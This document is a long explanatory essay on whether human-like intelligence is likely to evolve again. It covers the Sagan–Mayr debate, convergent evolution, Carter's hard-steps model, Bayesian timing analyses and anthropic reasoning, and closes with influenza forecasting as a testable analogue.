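In *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids* (1964), the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued that human beings are the product of a long and particular chain of causes, so we should not expect anything like them elsewhere. Species that die out do not evolve again, even on Earth. Sagan replied that the search was for the "functional equivalent of humans", which might live in the sea or have a different chemistry. Each pathway to such a creature might be very improbable, but there might be very many pathways. If there were a million, each with a chance of one in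 ten million, the total chance would be about 10 per cent.

Simpson's argument is sound for *Homo sapiens* but doesn't settle whether intelligence, described more broadly, would recur. Sagan's reply shows that intelligence could be likely to evolve, but nobody knows how many pathways lead to it.

Ernst Mayr pressed the case further in a 1995 exchange with Sagan, set out in full in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (Mayr and Sagan, 1996). Mayr guessed that there had been as many as 50 billion species since life began, only one of which achieved the intelligence needed for a civilisation. If there are 30 million species at a time and each lasts 100,000 years, about 300 new ones must appear every year to replace those that die out, which adds up to 50 billion in about 170 million years.

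Mayr contrasted this with eyes, which evolved many times because selection favours them. He could think of only two reasons why high intelligence had not also evolved many times. Either selection does not favour it, or it is extraordinarily difficult to acquire. Brains certainly use a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest.

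Sagan answered that a planet needs only one lineage to succeed. If we can generalise from life on Earth, as Mayr did, the lesson would be that a planet with an enormous number of species produces a technological one well within the lifetime of its star. Mayr's own figure supports this. If each of a planet's 50 billion species has a one in 50 billion chance, the expected number of successes is 1, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63 per cent.

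This does not show that Sagan was right, however. Intelligence has evolved at least once wherever anyone can do this calculation, so the true chance per species could be far lower than one in 50 billion. We can infer little from the number of species on Earth that did not evolve intelligence about how many other planets never produced an intelligent species.

Sagan also thought that, other things being equal, it is better to be smart than stupid. Mayr objected that bacteria, fungi and plants had never become smart. Sagan replied that some ancient microbes were our ancestors, but Mayr meant the lineages that had separated from ours. Those lineages have done well without brains for a very long time, so any advantage of intelligence must depend on a species' way of life.

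### Elephants' noses and isolated continents

The astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, criticised the evidence that Sagan and others had drawn from fossils. On a graph of EQ (brain size relative to body size) over the past 200 million years, the line leading to humans climbs steeply. Lineweaver says the graph has this shape because we picked the trait in which we are extreme. A graph of nose length in the elephant's lineage would show a similar climb, yet nobody thinks evolution in general favours long noses. In most lineages that separated from ours, relative brain size hardly changed.

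Birds, dolphins, and the group that includes carnivores and hoofed mammals are exceptions, since their brains grew after they had separated from our line. Lineweaver discounts them because they inherited the same genetic tools as we did. He calculates that the lineages that evolved eyes spent only about 500 million of their 4,000 million years apart (12 per cent). He expects creatures on another planet to share none of this history.

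Cephalopods weaken this objection. They share genes and nerve cells with us, but if our common ancestor had no brain, a large brain cannot have been a minor adjustment to something both groups inherited.

Lineweaver also cites cephalopods and dolphins as evidence that a large brain does not lead to technology. Octopuses have evolved separately from our lineage for some 600 million years, and dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million, yet neither has come close to building a radio telescope. Mussini replies that the figure for octopuses is misleading because their ancestors had shells and simple brains for most of that time. The most elaborate octopus brains probably evolved much later, after the animals lost their shells and became exposed to predators. Lineweaver's point about dolphins still stands, although animals that live in water and have no hands may be unusually unlikely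 to develop technology.

His best-known argument is that if human-like intelligence were so useful, species on separate continents should have evolved it independently. According to OpenMind's *Why Do Big Islands Give Rise to Such Unique Creatures* (2022), Australia was isolated for 55 to 100 million years without producing anything like a human, or even a primate.

This is better evidence than the number of species, because it includes failures in places where evolution ran largely on its own for a long time. But there were few such places. South America, Madagascar and New Zealand were also isolated for long periods. If each of these four landmasses had an even chance of producing human-like intelligence, all four would fail about one time in 16. The failures therefore count against the idea that such intelligence is nearly inevitable, but they are compatible with a substantial chance on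 each continent. Madagascar and New Zealand are also small, and small islands support fewer species.

The isolated continents did produce flexible problem-solvers. Monkeys reached South America more than 36 million years ago, probably on floating vegetation from Africa, and their descendants include capuchins, some of which crack nuts with stones. Songbirds, the group that includes crows, originated in Australia. The argument from continents therefore applies to language, cumulative culture and technology, but hardly to the first row of the table.

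### Precursors, extinct relatives and competition

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that human intelligence was a highly improbable step. They cite the neurobiologists Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke, who found no higher human ability without a precursor in other animals. Other animals also use tools, learn traditions, solve problems and communicate, so the difference may be one of degree. Conway Morris once argued that humans were inevitable, but Smithsonian Magazine reports that he now thinks other animals would never reach human mental abilities.

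Precursors make a second origin more plausible, but several lineages have had them for a long time. Going by Mussini's dates, the six groups have had fairly large brains for a combined total of perhaps 100 million years, and one of them produced human-like intelligence. One success in that time is compatible with a true rate anywhere from once in about 18 million years to once in about 4 billion years. Even these rates may be too high, because we could not have observed zero successes.

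Neanderthals, our extinct relatives, might count as another origin of intelligence. They had brains as large as ours, controlled fire and made complex tools, and their ancestors separated from ours more than half a million years ago. Whether they count as a separate origin depends on whether cumulative culture began before or after that split. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps needed to make stone tools over the past 3.3 million years. Until about 600,000 years ago, the tools took no more than about seven steps, and after that they took up to 18. Paige and Perreault infer that cumulative culture began around then. That is close to the time of the split, so Neanderthals and modern humans may have inherited it from the same ancestor or developed it in parallel. Either way, two such close relatives provide little evidence about whether intelligence would evolve again if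 evolution restarted from a point long before either existed.

In an exchange published by Scientific American, Richard Dawkins wrote that if humanoids were close to inevitable, they should have evolved on Earth more than once. He concluded that they are fairly improbable, but not so rare that we should expect none elsewhere.

Another reply is that the first such species prevents others. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our relatives, and that modern humans drove the others to extinction. Sagan made a similar point about civilisations when he asked whether the Aztecs would eventually have built radio telescopes if Europeans had not destroyed them.

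Competition from humans can explain why no second species with humanlike intelligence has appeared recently, but not why none appeared earlier. *Homo sapiens* has existed for only about 300,000 years, less than a thousandth of the time since the first animals with brains.

Intelligence might also have evolved earlier and left no trace. Mills and colleagues note that an industrial civilisation from tens of millions of years ago could be very hard to detect in rocks. Mussini thinks such a civilisation is unlikely to have existed, because the large brains and tool use it would have needed seem to have evolved mostly within the past 50 million years.

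### Whether intelligence helps a lineage survive

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) questions whether general intelligence is an advantage in the long run. Horseshoe crabs have existed without it for about 450 million years, 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Studies of mass extinctions have linked animals' survival to small bodies, varied diets and wide geographical ranges, but not to intelligence. A 2016 study by Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. Humans have also created new dangers for themselves, such as nuclear weapons. Klotz's wider aim is to question the case for building artificial general intelligence, which he thinks might share this liability.

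The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because it compares a whole group of species with a single one. Most species last no more than a few million years, and many groups without intelligence have died out. The evidence from mass extinctions is also limited, since no species able to store food or plan for a disaster existed during any of the major ones. Large brains also have benefits. Daniel Sol and colleagues found that birds with larger brains for their size die at lower rates in the wild. Klotz accepts that 300,000 years is too short a record to settle the matter.

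If he is right, counting living cases would underestimate how often human-like intelligence evolves. If such a species arose once every 50 million years on average and lasted one million years, the chance of finding one alive at a random moment would be only about 2 per cent. A forecaster therefore has to distinguish the chance that such a species would ever arise in a replay from the chance that one would exist at a given time.

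### Evidence that would change the count

The number of known independent origins of flexible problem-solving would fall if better experiments showed that simple trial and error explains most of the results, or if large brains turned out to have other uses. The neuroscientist Paul Manger argued in 2006 that whales evolved large brains to generate heat in cold water, though most whale researchers disagree. Crows and parrots are fairly close relatives, so fossils showing that their common ancestor already had a large forebrain would reduce two origins to one.

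A second origin of language or cumulative culture would matter much more than a seventh origin of problem-solving. The best evidence would be a long record of another species improving a skill well beyond what any individual could invent. Archaeologists have started to look for such records. At a site in Brazil, Tiago Falótico and colleagues found that capuchins had used stone tools for about 3,000 years and that the size of the stones had changed, though not in a way that suggests steady improvement.

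A radio signal from another planet would be stronger evidence still if life there had begun independently of life on Earth, because all three outcomes would then have arisen a second time. Finding no signal is much weaker evidence, because astronomers have searched only a small part of the galaxy and a civilisation might not send signals we could detect.

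## The timing of life's history and the problem of a single example

Human-like intelligence has one known origin. Biologists could have noticed an absence of wings, but nobody would have existed to notice an absence of intelligence. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can come only from places where observers evolved. The single origin of intelligence on Earth cannot be counted as evidence in the same way as an origin of wings. Some scientists have therefore asked, instead of counting origins, whether the timing of events in Earth's history shows how likely those events were.

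### What our own existence shows

Whether intelligence arises on one in ten suitable planets or one in ten thousand, everyone who wonders how common it is lives on a planet where it arose. Our existence is equally expected either way, so it is not evidence for one figure over the other.

It does count against extremely low figures. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, calculate where the limit lies. If there are N suitable planets and observers arise on each with probability p, the chance that there are any observers at all is

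1 − (1 − p)^N.

With a million planets, the chance of at least one success is almost 100 per cent for any p above one in 100,000. It falls to 63 per cent when p is one in a million, and to 0.1 per cent when p is one in a billion. Our existence is therefore evidence that p is not much smaller than 1/N, where N is the number of suitable planets. N may be far larger than a million, in which case much lower values of p also fit.

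Some philosophers think that our existence is stronger evidence than this. Under the self-indication assumption, a hypothesis becomes more probable in proportion to the number of observers it implies. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compares two possible universes, one with 10 civilisations and one with 10 billion. All else being equal, the assumption makes the second a billion times more probable, so it strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily.

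Brewer and colleagues show that, by a similar rule, a woman who had spent her whole life in a cell could become 99.9 per cent sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand, without knowing any chemistry or astronomy. They reject the rule for that reason, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set the self-indication assumption aside. Philosophers have not agreed on a replacement.

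*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) gives another reason to treat life on Earth as evidence. On its account, Earth was an ordinary planet of its kind before life began, so we should ask how probable it was at that point that life would arise here. Life's appearance then favours hypotheses that made it likely. This would be a good argument if somebody had picked Earth at random more than four billion years ago and then checked whether life arose. But we study Earth because we evolved on it, so we would find that life arose here however unlikely that was.

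### Carter's three timescales

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that the date of our arrival is informative even though our existence is not. His reasoning, as Mills and colleagues describe it, starts from a coincidence. Earth was nearly 5 billion years old when humans appeared, and the Sun's stable lifetime is only about twice that, at about 10 billion years. Carter compared these figures with the unknown average time that evolution would need to produce intelligent observers on a planet like Earth if the planet lasted for ever.

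If that average were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, say 100 million years, we should have appeared while Earth was young. If it were about the same as the Sun's lifetime, that would be a strange coincidence, because the nuclear reactions that power the Sun have nothing to do with mutation and selection. Carter concluded that the average is much longer than the Sun's lifetime. In that case, most planets like Earth never produce observers. The few that do must produce them before their star makes the planet uninhabitable, and this usually takes a good part of the available time, which is roughly what we find on Earth.

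Each stage of this argument assumes that the time evolution takes is independent of the star's lifetime. The astrophysicist Mario Livio questioned this in *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?* Life on land needs an ozone layer to block ultraviolet light, and the time this layer takes to form may depend on the star. If evolution is slower around longer-lived stars, the coincidence Carter noticed does not imply that civilisations are rare.

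### Hard steps and the power of t

Carter thought that evolution would be so slow because it has to pass through difficult stages. A hard step is a necessary step whose expected waiting time is much longer than the time available. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) compares this to throwing two sixes in a row with one die, which takes 42 throws on average. A player with hundreds of throws will almost certainly succeed, but one with only a dozen has about a 24 per cent chance, so for that player it is a moderately hard step.

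Let λ be the chance per unit of time that a given step happens. If the step is hard, the chance that it has happened by time t is close to λt. Now suppose that two hard steps must happen in order. The chance that the first happens in a brief interval ds around time s is λ₁ds, which leaves t − s for the second, whose chance is then λ₂(t − s). Adding this up over every s from 0 to t gives λ₁λ₂t²/2. Each further step adds another power of t, so for n steps

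P(all n steps done by time t) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × tⁿ/n!

In Carter's model, late arrivals are therefore much more common than early ones. Among planets that complete all n hard steps within a habitable window of length T, the share that have done so by time t is (t/T)ⁿ. With five hard steps, only (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent, finish in the first half of the window.

The rates λ₁, λ₂ and so on have cancelled out, which has a surprising consequence for the intermediate steps. On the successful planets, the dates of the n steps are distributed as if someone had dropped n points at random onto a line of length T. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps, counting the stretch before the first step and the stretch after the last. Each gap has the same average length,

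T/(n + 1).

Earth became habitable about 4.4 billion years ago and may remain suitable for complex life for roughly another billion, so the habitable period, T, is about 5.5 billion years. Five hard steps would give average gaps of 5.5/6, or about 0.9 billion years.

The most commonly proposed candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, the complex (eukaryotic) cell, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Mills and colleagues find that the gaps between these five average 0.84 billion years, with the shortest at 0.5 to 0.6 billion and the longest at 1.1 to 1.4 billion. The time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable is also about as long as one gap, as the model predicts.

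### What the spacing can and cannot reveal

The match doesn't show how hard the steps were. Suppose that each of five steps had an expected wait of 55 billion years, ten times the length of the window. The formula gives a planet a 0.1⁵/120 chance of completing them all, or about one in 12 million. If each expected wait were 550 billion years, the chance would be about one in 1.2 trillion. In a galaxy with 5 billion suitable planets, the shorter waits would produce about 400 planets with intelligent life, and the longer waits would probably produce none. But on any planet that succeeded, the average gap would be 0.9 billion years in both cases.

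The number of hard steps is also uncertain, because estimates of it depend on how long Earth will remain habitable. In 1983 Carter assumed that about 5 of the Sun's 10 billion years were left. Setting 10/(n + 1) equal to 5 gives a single hard step, and he allowed for one or two. When climate models cut the estimated remaining time to about 1 billion years, he raised his estimate to between four and eight, with five or six as the best fit. Robert Graham, Itay Halevy and Dorian Abbot have since argued in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) that plants may survive longer, perhaps 1.8 billion years. The total window would then be about 6.2 billion years, which suggests two or three hard steps. They add that intelligence could still be extremely rare, because even a single step can be arbitrarily improbable.

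The even gaps support Carter's model less than they seem to. Points dropped at random rarely fall at regular intervals. With five steps in 5.5 billion years, the standard deviation of each gap is about 0.8 billion years, almost as large as the average gap, and the chance that all four gaps between the steps would be at least half a billion years long is about 10 per cent. The candidates are therefore spaced somewhat more regularly than hard steps usually would be. Part of the reason may be how people choose them, since the economist Robin Hanson and the Earth scientist Andrew Watson both proposed even spacing as a test of whether an event belongs on the list. A researcher who has applied that test can't also count even spacing as confirmation of the model.

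Catastrophes may also affect the timing of hard steps. In Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall's model, presented in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, evolution may take an easier path to a dead end before it completes a hard step. For example, one form of life may fill the available space but have little capacity to become more complex. A catastrophe can end this situation and give the hard step another chance. Hard steps may then occur close together, so a count that assumes even gaps could miss some of them.

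### Late windows instead of hard steps

Mills and colleagues accept that the five candidates fit Carter's model, but explain their dates differently. They think that each step may have been quite likely once Earth's surface permitted it, and that Earth took billions of years to become suitable. Carter saw no obvious cause that would have delayed our arrival, so he dismissed the idea that evolution is quick. Mills and colleagues reply that geologists can think of many such causes.

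Their main example is oxygen. The atmosphere contained almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, when about half of Earth's history had passed. It then held a modest amount for more than a billion years and settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present level. Open fires need about 88 per cent, so a civilisation based on burning fuel could hardly have arisen before oxygen neared its present level. Complex cells need far less, perhaps 0.4 per cent or lower. It is uncertain how much the first animals needed, and geologists still disagree about whether lack of oxygen held them back.

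On this view, the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and will last about another billion years, so we appeared less than a third of the way through it. By Carter's rule, that suggests at most about one hard step since the window opened.

The air took a long time to fill with oxygen, and because nearly all of the oxygen came from living things, the delay may itself reflect a hard step. Carter took this position in 2007, treating the rise of oxygen as a consequence of two of his proposed steps, the evolution of oxygen-producing bacteria and the evolution of sexual reproduction. Mills and colleagues argue that once the bacteria existed, the rise was probably only a matter of time, though estimates of how much time run from about 100,000 years to hundreds of millions. They explain less about why the bacteria appeared when they did. Some researchers think that the early oceans were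 too hot for them, at more than 70 °C, but many climate models give temperatures between 0 and 40 °C.

### Why a trait might have only one origin

Carter's followers usually pick hard steps from traits with a single origin, because they assume an easy step would have happened more than once. Mills and colleagues give three reasons why an easy step might still appear to have happened only once.

One possible explanation for apparently unique innovations is that the record of their other origins has been lost. In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found that unique innovations were much more likely than repeated ones to date from before 540 million years ago, for which the fossil record is poor. He also found that, among groups with a fossil record that had independently evolved a repeated innovation fairly recently, between 50 and 75 per cent contained five species or fewer. Such small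 groups can easily die out without a trace.

The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* shows how this could happen. Plants and most algae capture light with chloroplasts, which descend from a cyanobacterium that one of their ancestors took in more than a billion years ago. The ancestors of *Paulinella* took in a different cyanobacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago, and it has become a working part of the cell. Biologists had long thought that such an event had happened only once. They know of three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If the *Paulinella* lineage had arisen a billion years ago and then died out, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised it as a second origin.

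*Paulinella* is good evidence that a count of one can be wrong, but weaker evidence about the five candidates, because its ancestors were already complex cells, which can engulf other cells. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that the simple cells that gave rise to the first complex cell apparently lacked the machinery to do this, so biologists still have to explain how one of them acquired another.

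A successful first origin can also prevent later ones by filling the available niche. Bacteria evolved the ability to live on light twice, once with chlorophyll and once with a purple pigment. Anthony Burnetti and William Ratcliff modelled the two systems and found that the chlorophyll system uses light more efficiently while the purple one uses protein more efficiently, which leaves little room for a third. However, an occupied niche does not always stop newcomers, since *Paulinella* acquired its light-gathering parts in waters already full of algae.

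Life may also have changed the conditions that made a step possible. Chemists think that life began without free oxygen, which would have destroyed many of the necessary compounds. Once bacteria had added oxygen to the air, the same process could hardly begin again. Earth's history since then would therefore be poor evidence of how likely life is to start on a young planet.

These explanations fit Earth's record about as well as the idea that the steps were improbable, because a single origin is compatible with almost any chance of recurrence. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, but they suggest that telescopes could help test it by measuring the atmospheres of other Earth-like planets. Oxygen-rich atmospheres should be rare if oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, and common on planets that are old enough if no step was hard.

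### Hanson's reply

In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson divides the steps between dead matter and advanced civilisation into four kinds. An enabling step can't happen until outside conditions change. A delay takes a roughly fixed time. A try-try step is a repeated search for a rare solution, with the same chance of success in every period. Carter's hard steps are slow try-try steps. A try-once step happens early or never. For example, a planet that forms with the wrong amount of water stays that way.

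Hanson grants that any one event in Earth's history could have been an enabling step or a delay, but he objects that this does not explain the whole pattern. The origin of life took about 0.4 billion years, the major changes came at roughly similar intervals, and Earth has about a billion years left before the Sun makes it too hot. Carter's model explains why these times would be similar. If oxygen and other conditions set the dates, there is no reason for the intervals to resemble the time remaining.

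He also argues from the apparent emptiness of space. If civilisations often arose and some of them spread between the stars, astronomers should see signs of them. Hanson estimates that civilisations visible at great distances appear about once per million galaxies. He attributes this rarity to the combined improbability of all the steps leading to such a civilisation, which he calls the Great Filter. If none of the steps behind us was hard, then either we passed a very unlikely try-once step or most of the filter lies ahead of us. Hanson complains that Mills and colleagues do not say which.

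His argument from intervals is the weaker of the two. The intervals are only roughly alike, random hard steps would not usually be so regular, and the time remaining might be nearer two billion years than one. The empty sky is better evidence, because a civilisation that had spread across whole galaxies would be much easier to notice than a radio signal. But it is evidence about how common intelligence is only if civilisations commonly expand in that way. If they nearly always stay near their home planets or die out, intelligence could be common without being visible.

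The two accounts can also be combined. Hanson notes that if there was only one hard step, Carter's reasoning applies to the part of the window left over after the delays. Oxygen could then explain why animals appeared so late, while a step such as the origin of the complex cell could still have required extraordinary luck.

### Probabilities from a handful of dates

Several researchers have tried to turn these dates into probabilities using Bayesian statistics. They give each hypothesis a probability before considering the evidence, called the prior, and multiply it by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true.

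Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, applied this to the origin of life. Life seems to have begun soon after Earth became habitable, which suggests that it begins easily. But if intelligence takes billions of years to follow, observers will only find themselves on planets where life began early. Spiegel and Turner found that the estimated chance of life depended mostly on the prior, and that the evidence was consistent with an arbitrarily low chance. They thought a single case of life with a separate origin would be much stronger evidence that life begins easily than the early date is.

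Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, looked for a result that does not depend on the prior. He assumed that life originates and intelligence then evolves, each at a constant but unknown rate. He compared two extreme hypotheses, that life usually starts quickly and that it usually takes far longer than the time available.

His formula follows from simple geometry when intelligence is slow to evolve. If life is also slow to start, all pairs of waiting times that add up to less than T are equally likely on successful planets. Plotted on a graph, they fill a triangle with area T²/2. Fossils show only that life had begun by some time t after Earth became habitable, which places Earth somewhere in a patch with area t². The probability of landing in that patch is 2t²/T². If life starts quickly, the corresponding probability is t/T. Dividing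 the second probability by the first gives the odds in favour of a quick start,

T/(2t).

Kipping took T as 5.3 billion years. The oldest undisputed microfossils put t at 0.94 billion years, which gives odds of 2.8 to 1 in favour of a quick start. Using disputed traces of carbon in a crystal 4.1 billion years old instead raises the odds to 8.7 to 1. Both figures are minimums, because the odds rise if intelligence evolves faster.

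Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, updated the odds that life starts quickly after another group estimated that the last common ancestor of all living things lived 4.2 billion years ago. The odds rose to 13 to 1 and stayed above 10 to 1 whatever he assumed about Earth's remaining lifetime. He notes that the date might be wrong and that Earth-like planets could be rare.

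Another reason for caution is that the odds assume both hypotheses were equally plausible at the start. Someone who had given a quick start one chance in a thousand should raise that to only about 1.3 per cent. The formula also assumes that only one slow process followed the origin of life. If several hard steps followed, life had to begin early to leave time for them, so its early start would be less surprising even if its origin was also a hard step. With n hard steps in total, the same reasoning gives odds of roughly T/(nt), or about 5 to 1 for five steps and the 4.2-billion-year date.

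Kipping's results for intelligence are much less definite. He could rule out that it usually evolves quickly, because on Earth it took billions of years. But he found odds of only about 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely reappear if Earth's history were rerun.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues were far more pessimistic. They considered up to four transitions (the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) and assumed that each had a constant chance of happening once the previous one was complete. Their prior gave equal weight to every tenfold range of expected waiting times, from about the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10¹⁰ billion years. They corrected for the fact that we could only observe a history in which every transition had happened. The table gives the probability that the expected waiting times are short enough for intelligence to have more than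 a 1 per cent chance of evolving while Earth is habitable. The ranges reflect different choices of transitions and dates.

| Number of transitions | Before using the dates | After using the dates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 1.2% to 6.8% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.2% to 0.6% |
| 4 | 18% | 0.03% to 0.3% |

The dates have this effect because they rule out short expected waits but not long ones. A transition that took a billion years on Earth is unlikely to have an expected wait of 100 million years. Long waits remain possible because observers always find that every transition necessary for their existence happened in time. The possible waits therefore run from roughly 1 billion to 10¹⁰ billion years. This span contains ten tenfold ranges, more than nine of which lie beyond the lifetime of Earth's biosphere.

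The result therefore depends heavily on the upper limit of the prior. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that, with three transitions, they would have to cap expected waits at about 40 billion years to get even a 10 per cent probability that intelligence had a better than one in ten chance of arising. They consider such a cap unrealistic, since nobody knows how many rare accidents a transition may have needed. They are probably right that we cannot exclude very long waits, but that does not show that the waits were long.

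They also tested the idea that oxygen caused the delay, by assuming that vertebrates could move onto land only after oxygen had risen and that intelligence could evolve only after that. Shorter waits became more plausible, but more than 60 per cent of the probability still lay on waits that left intelligence with less than a one in a trillion chance of evolving. Their conclusion would change much more with evidence that a transition had a second independent origin, which would rule out extremely long waits for it, or with the self-indication assumption, which would produce high probabilities of intelligence almost regardless of the dates.

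Hard steps also lead Snyder-Beattie and colleagues to predict that planets around red dwarfs will prove hostile to complex life. Red dwarfs are small, faint stars that last about a hundred times as long as the Sun. The chance of finishing n hard steps within time t grows as tⁿ, so a planet with a hundred times as long would be 10,000 times as likely to finish two steps and ten billion times as likely to finish five. If red dwarfs had habitable planets like ours, most observers should live around them, but we don't. Climate models and telescopes may be able to check the prediction.

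Brewer and colleagues explain why the early start of life leaves pessimistic answers open. They assume that life begins at the same constant rate λ on each of N habitable planets, and that every planet with life has the same number of observers, whenever life began there. They also treat each of us as if someone had picked us at random from all observers. If life began on Earth at time t, the likelihood of λ is then proportional to

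(1 − e^(−NλT)) × λe^(−λt)/(1 − e^(−λT)).

The first factor, the chance that life arises on at least one of the planets, matters only when λ is so low that life would probably not exist anywhere. The rest takes account of the date when life began. With t at 0.5 billion years and T at 5.5 billion, the best-fitting rate is about two origins per billion years. This rate makes the evidence only about four times as probable as a rate a thousand or a million times lower. A factor of four offers some encouragement to someone already inclined to think that life is common, but it is not enough to move a sceptic far.

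### Evolution's success and machine intelligence

The observer selection effect also bears on how hard it is to engineer human-level intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, human engineers should be able to do the same before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, object that evolution's success does not show that the task was easy. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and in both cases every civilisation would find that evolution had produced it on its own planet.

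Shulman and Bostrom then looked for evidence that the selection effect does not undermine, and one source is convergent evolution. Our existence required our own ancestors to evolve intelligence, but it did not require octopuses or crows to do so. If the basic methods of flexible problem-solving were almost impossible to evolve, we should not expect to find them in lineages that separated from ours before brains existed. The selection effect therefore does not weaken the evidence from other animals, at least about the steps taken since they shared an ancestor with us. This evidence does not show whether earlier steps, such as the origin of nerve cells, were hard, or whether the later steps to language and technology were.

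Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion depends on how one reasons about observers. The self-indication assumption makes it likely that intelligence evolves easily, almost regardless of the evidence. Under the main alternatives, they found that intelligence might still be extremely hard to evolve, but that the evolutionary record rules out many particular ways it could be hard. They therefore thought that evolution's success in producing intelligence should somewhat raise our confidence that machine intelligence is achievable.

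Shulman and Bostrom also asked whether engineers could repeat evolution on a computer. They estimated that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ nerve cells at any time, most of them in insects. Simulating a billion years of these cells' activity within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second, whereas the fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation by selecting only for intelligence, since natural selection also acts on other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the reduction would be a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

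Engineers have since made great progress without repeating evolution. But people designed today's AI systems and trained them largely on human-written text, so much of the systems' ability comes from human culture, and they are not an independent origin of intelligence. They show what one intelligent species can build, but they provide very little evidence about how often evolution would produce such a species.

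## Scored forecasts, parallel social experiments and surveys of scientists

Nobody can check the probabilities that Kipping and Snyder-Beattie's group calculated, because Earth's history has run only once. In a few other fields, people forecast outcomes that depend on chance and history, and later find out whether they were right. Influenza is the best biological example, because the virus evolves fast enough for forecasters to check their predictions every year.

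### How to forecast a virus

A/H3N2 evolves the fastest of the common influenza viruses. Its surface protein haemagglutinin, which antibodies attack, gains three or four amino acid changes a year, so people's immunity to earlier strains gradually becomes less effective. Most manufacturers grow the virus for their vaccines in chicken eggs, which takes six to eight months. Experts at the World Health Organization therefore have to choose a vaccine strain about a year before the peak of the season it is for.

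In 2014 Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig published a method for predicting which strains would spread. They gave each strain a fitness f, which was higher if it had new mutations in the parts of haemagglutinin where antibodies attach, since these help the virus to escape immunity. Mutations elsewhere in the protein lowered f, because they are mostly harmful. The forecast then follows from a simple rule of growth. If clade i (a group of viruses descended from one ancestor) now has a share xᵢ of the virus population, its share after time t will be

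xᵢe^(fᵢt) / Σ xⱼe^(fⱼt),

where the sum covers every clade in circulation. Suppose one clade has a share of 20 per cent and a fitness of 1.5 per year, and all the others have a fitness of 0. After a year its share will be 0.2e^1.5/(0.2e^1.5 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent.

Łuksza and Lässig tested the method on past seasons, using only data from before each one. For H1N1, the other main type of influenza A in people, they examined 81 clades with shares above 10 per cent, and correctly predicted growth in 88 per cent of cases and decline in 63 per cent. Their results for H3N2 were somewhat better. Fitness models still inform the choice of vaccine strains, according to *Concepts and methods for predicting viral evolution* (2024).

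Later researchers found it harder to predict the fate of single mutations. If a mutation doesn't affect fitness, its chance of eventually taking over equals its current share, so one found in 30 per cent of viruses has a 30 per cent chance. Barrat-Charlaix, Huddleston and colleagues (2021), in *Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses*, found that current share was indeed the best predictor. Knowing that a mutation was in a part of the protein that antibodies attack helped very little.

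Mutations that had arisen in several lineages were somewhat more likely to take over, so convergence was a moderately useful clue. It may be more useful for predicting the rare mutations that let the virus escape much of the population's immunity. Turner, Pattinson and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the antigenic evolution of seasonal influenza viruses using phylogenetic convergence*, looked back at the mutations that had caused such escapes in H3N2. Nearly all of them had been among a handful of candidates that separate lineages were already acquiring. Biologists similarly infer from the repeated evolution of eyes that eyes would evolve again, but influenza researchers can check their predictions against the mutations that later spread.

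### Errors at three months and at twelve

Huddleston and Bedford (2025), in *Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy*, measured how quickly such forecasts get worse. They used H3N2 sequences from 2005 to 2019 to make forecasts from many past dates, allowing for the delay, typically about three months, before a sequence reached the public database. The table covers clades that already had a share of at least 10 per cent. An error of 20 points means, for example, that a clade reached 60 per cent when the forecast was 40 per cent.

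| Months ahead | Average error in a clade's share | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 points | 50 points |
| 6 | 15 points | 75 points |
| 9 | 19 points | 79 points |
| 12 | 20 points | 78 points |

Half of the 12-month errors were 12 points or less, so these forecasts are informative, but a few were almost as wrong as possible. Huddleston and Bedford also found the growth of a small clade harder to forecast than its decline. They trained their model on some of the same years, so it may do a little worse in new seasons.

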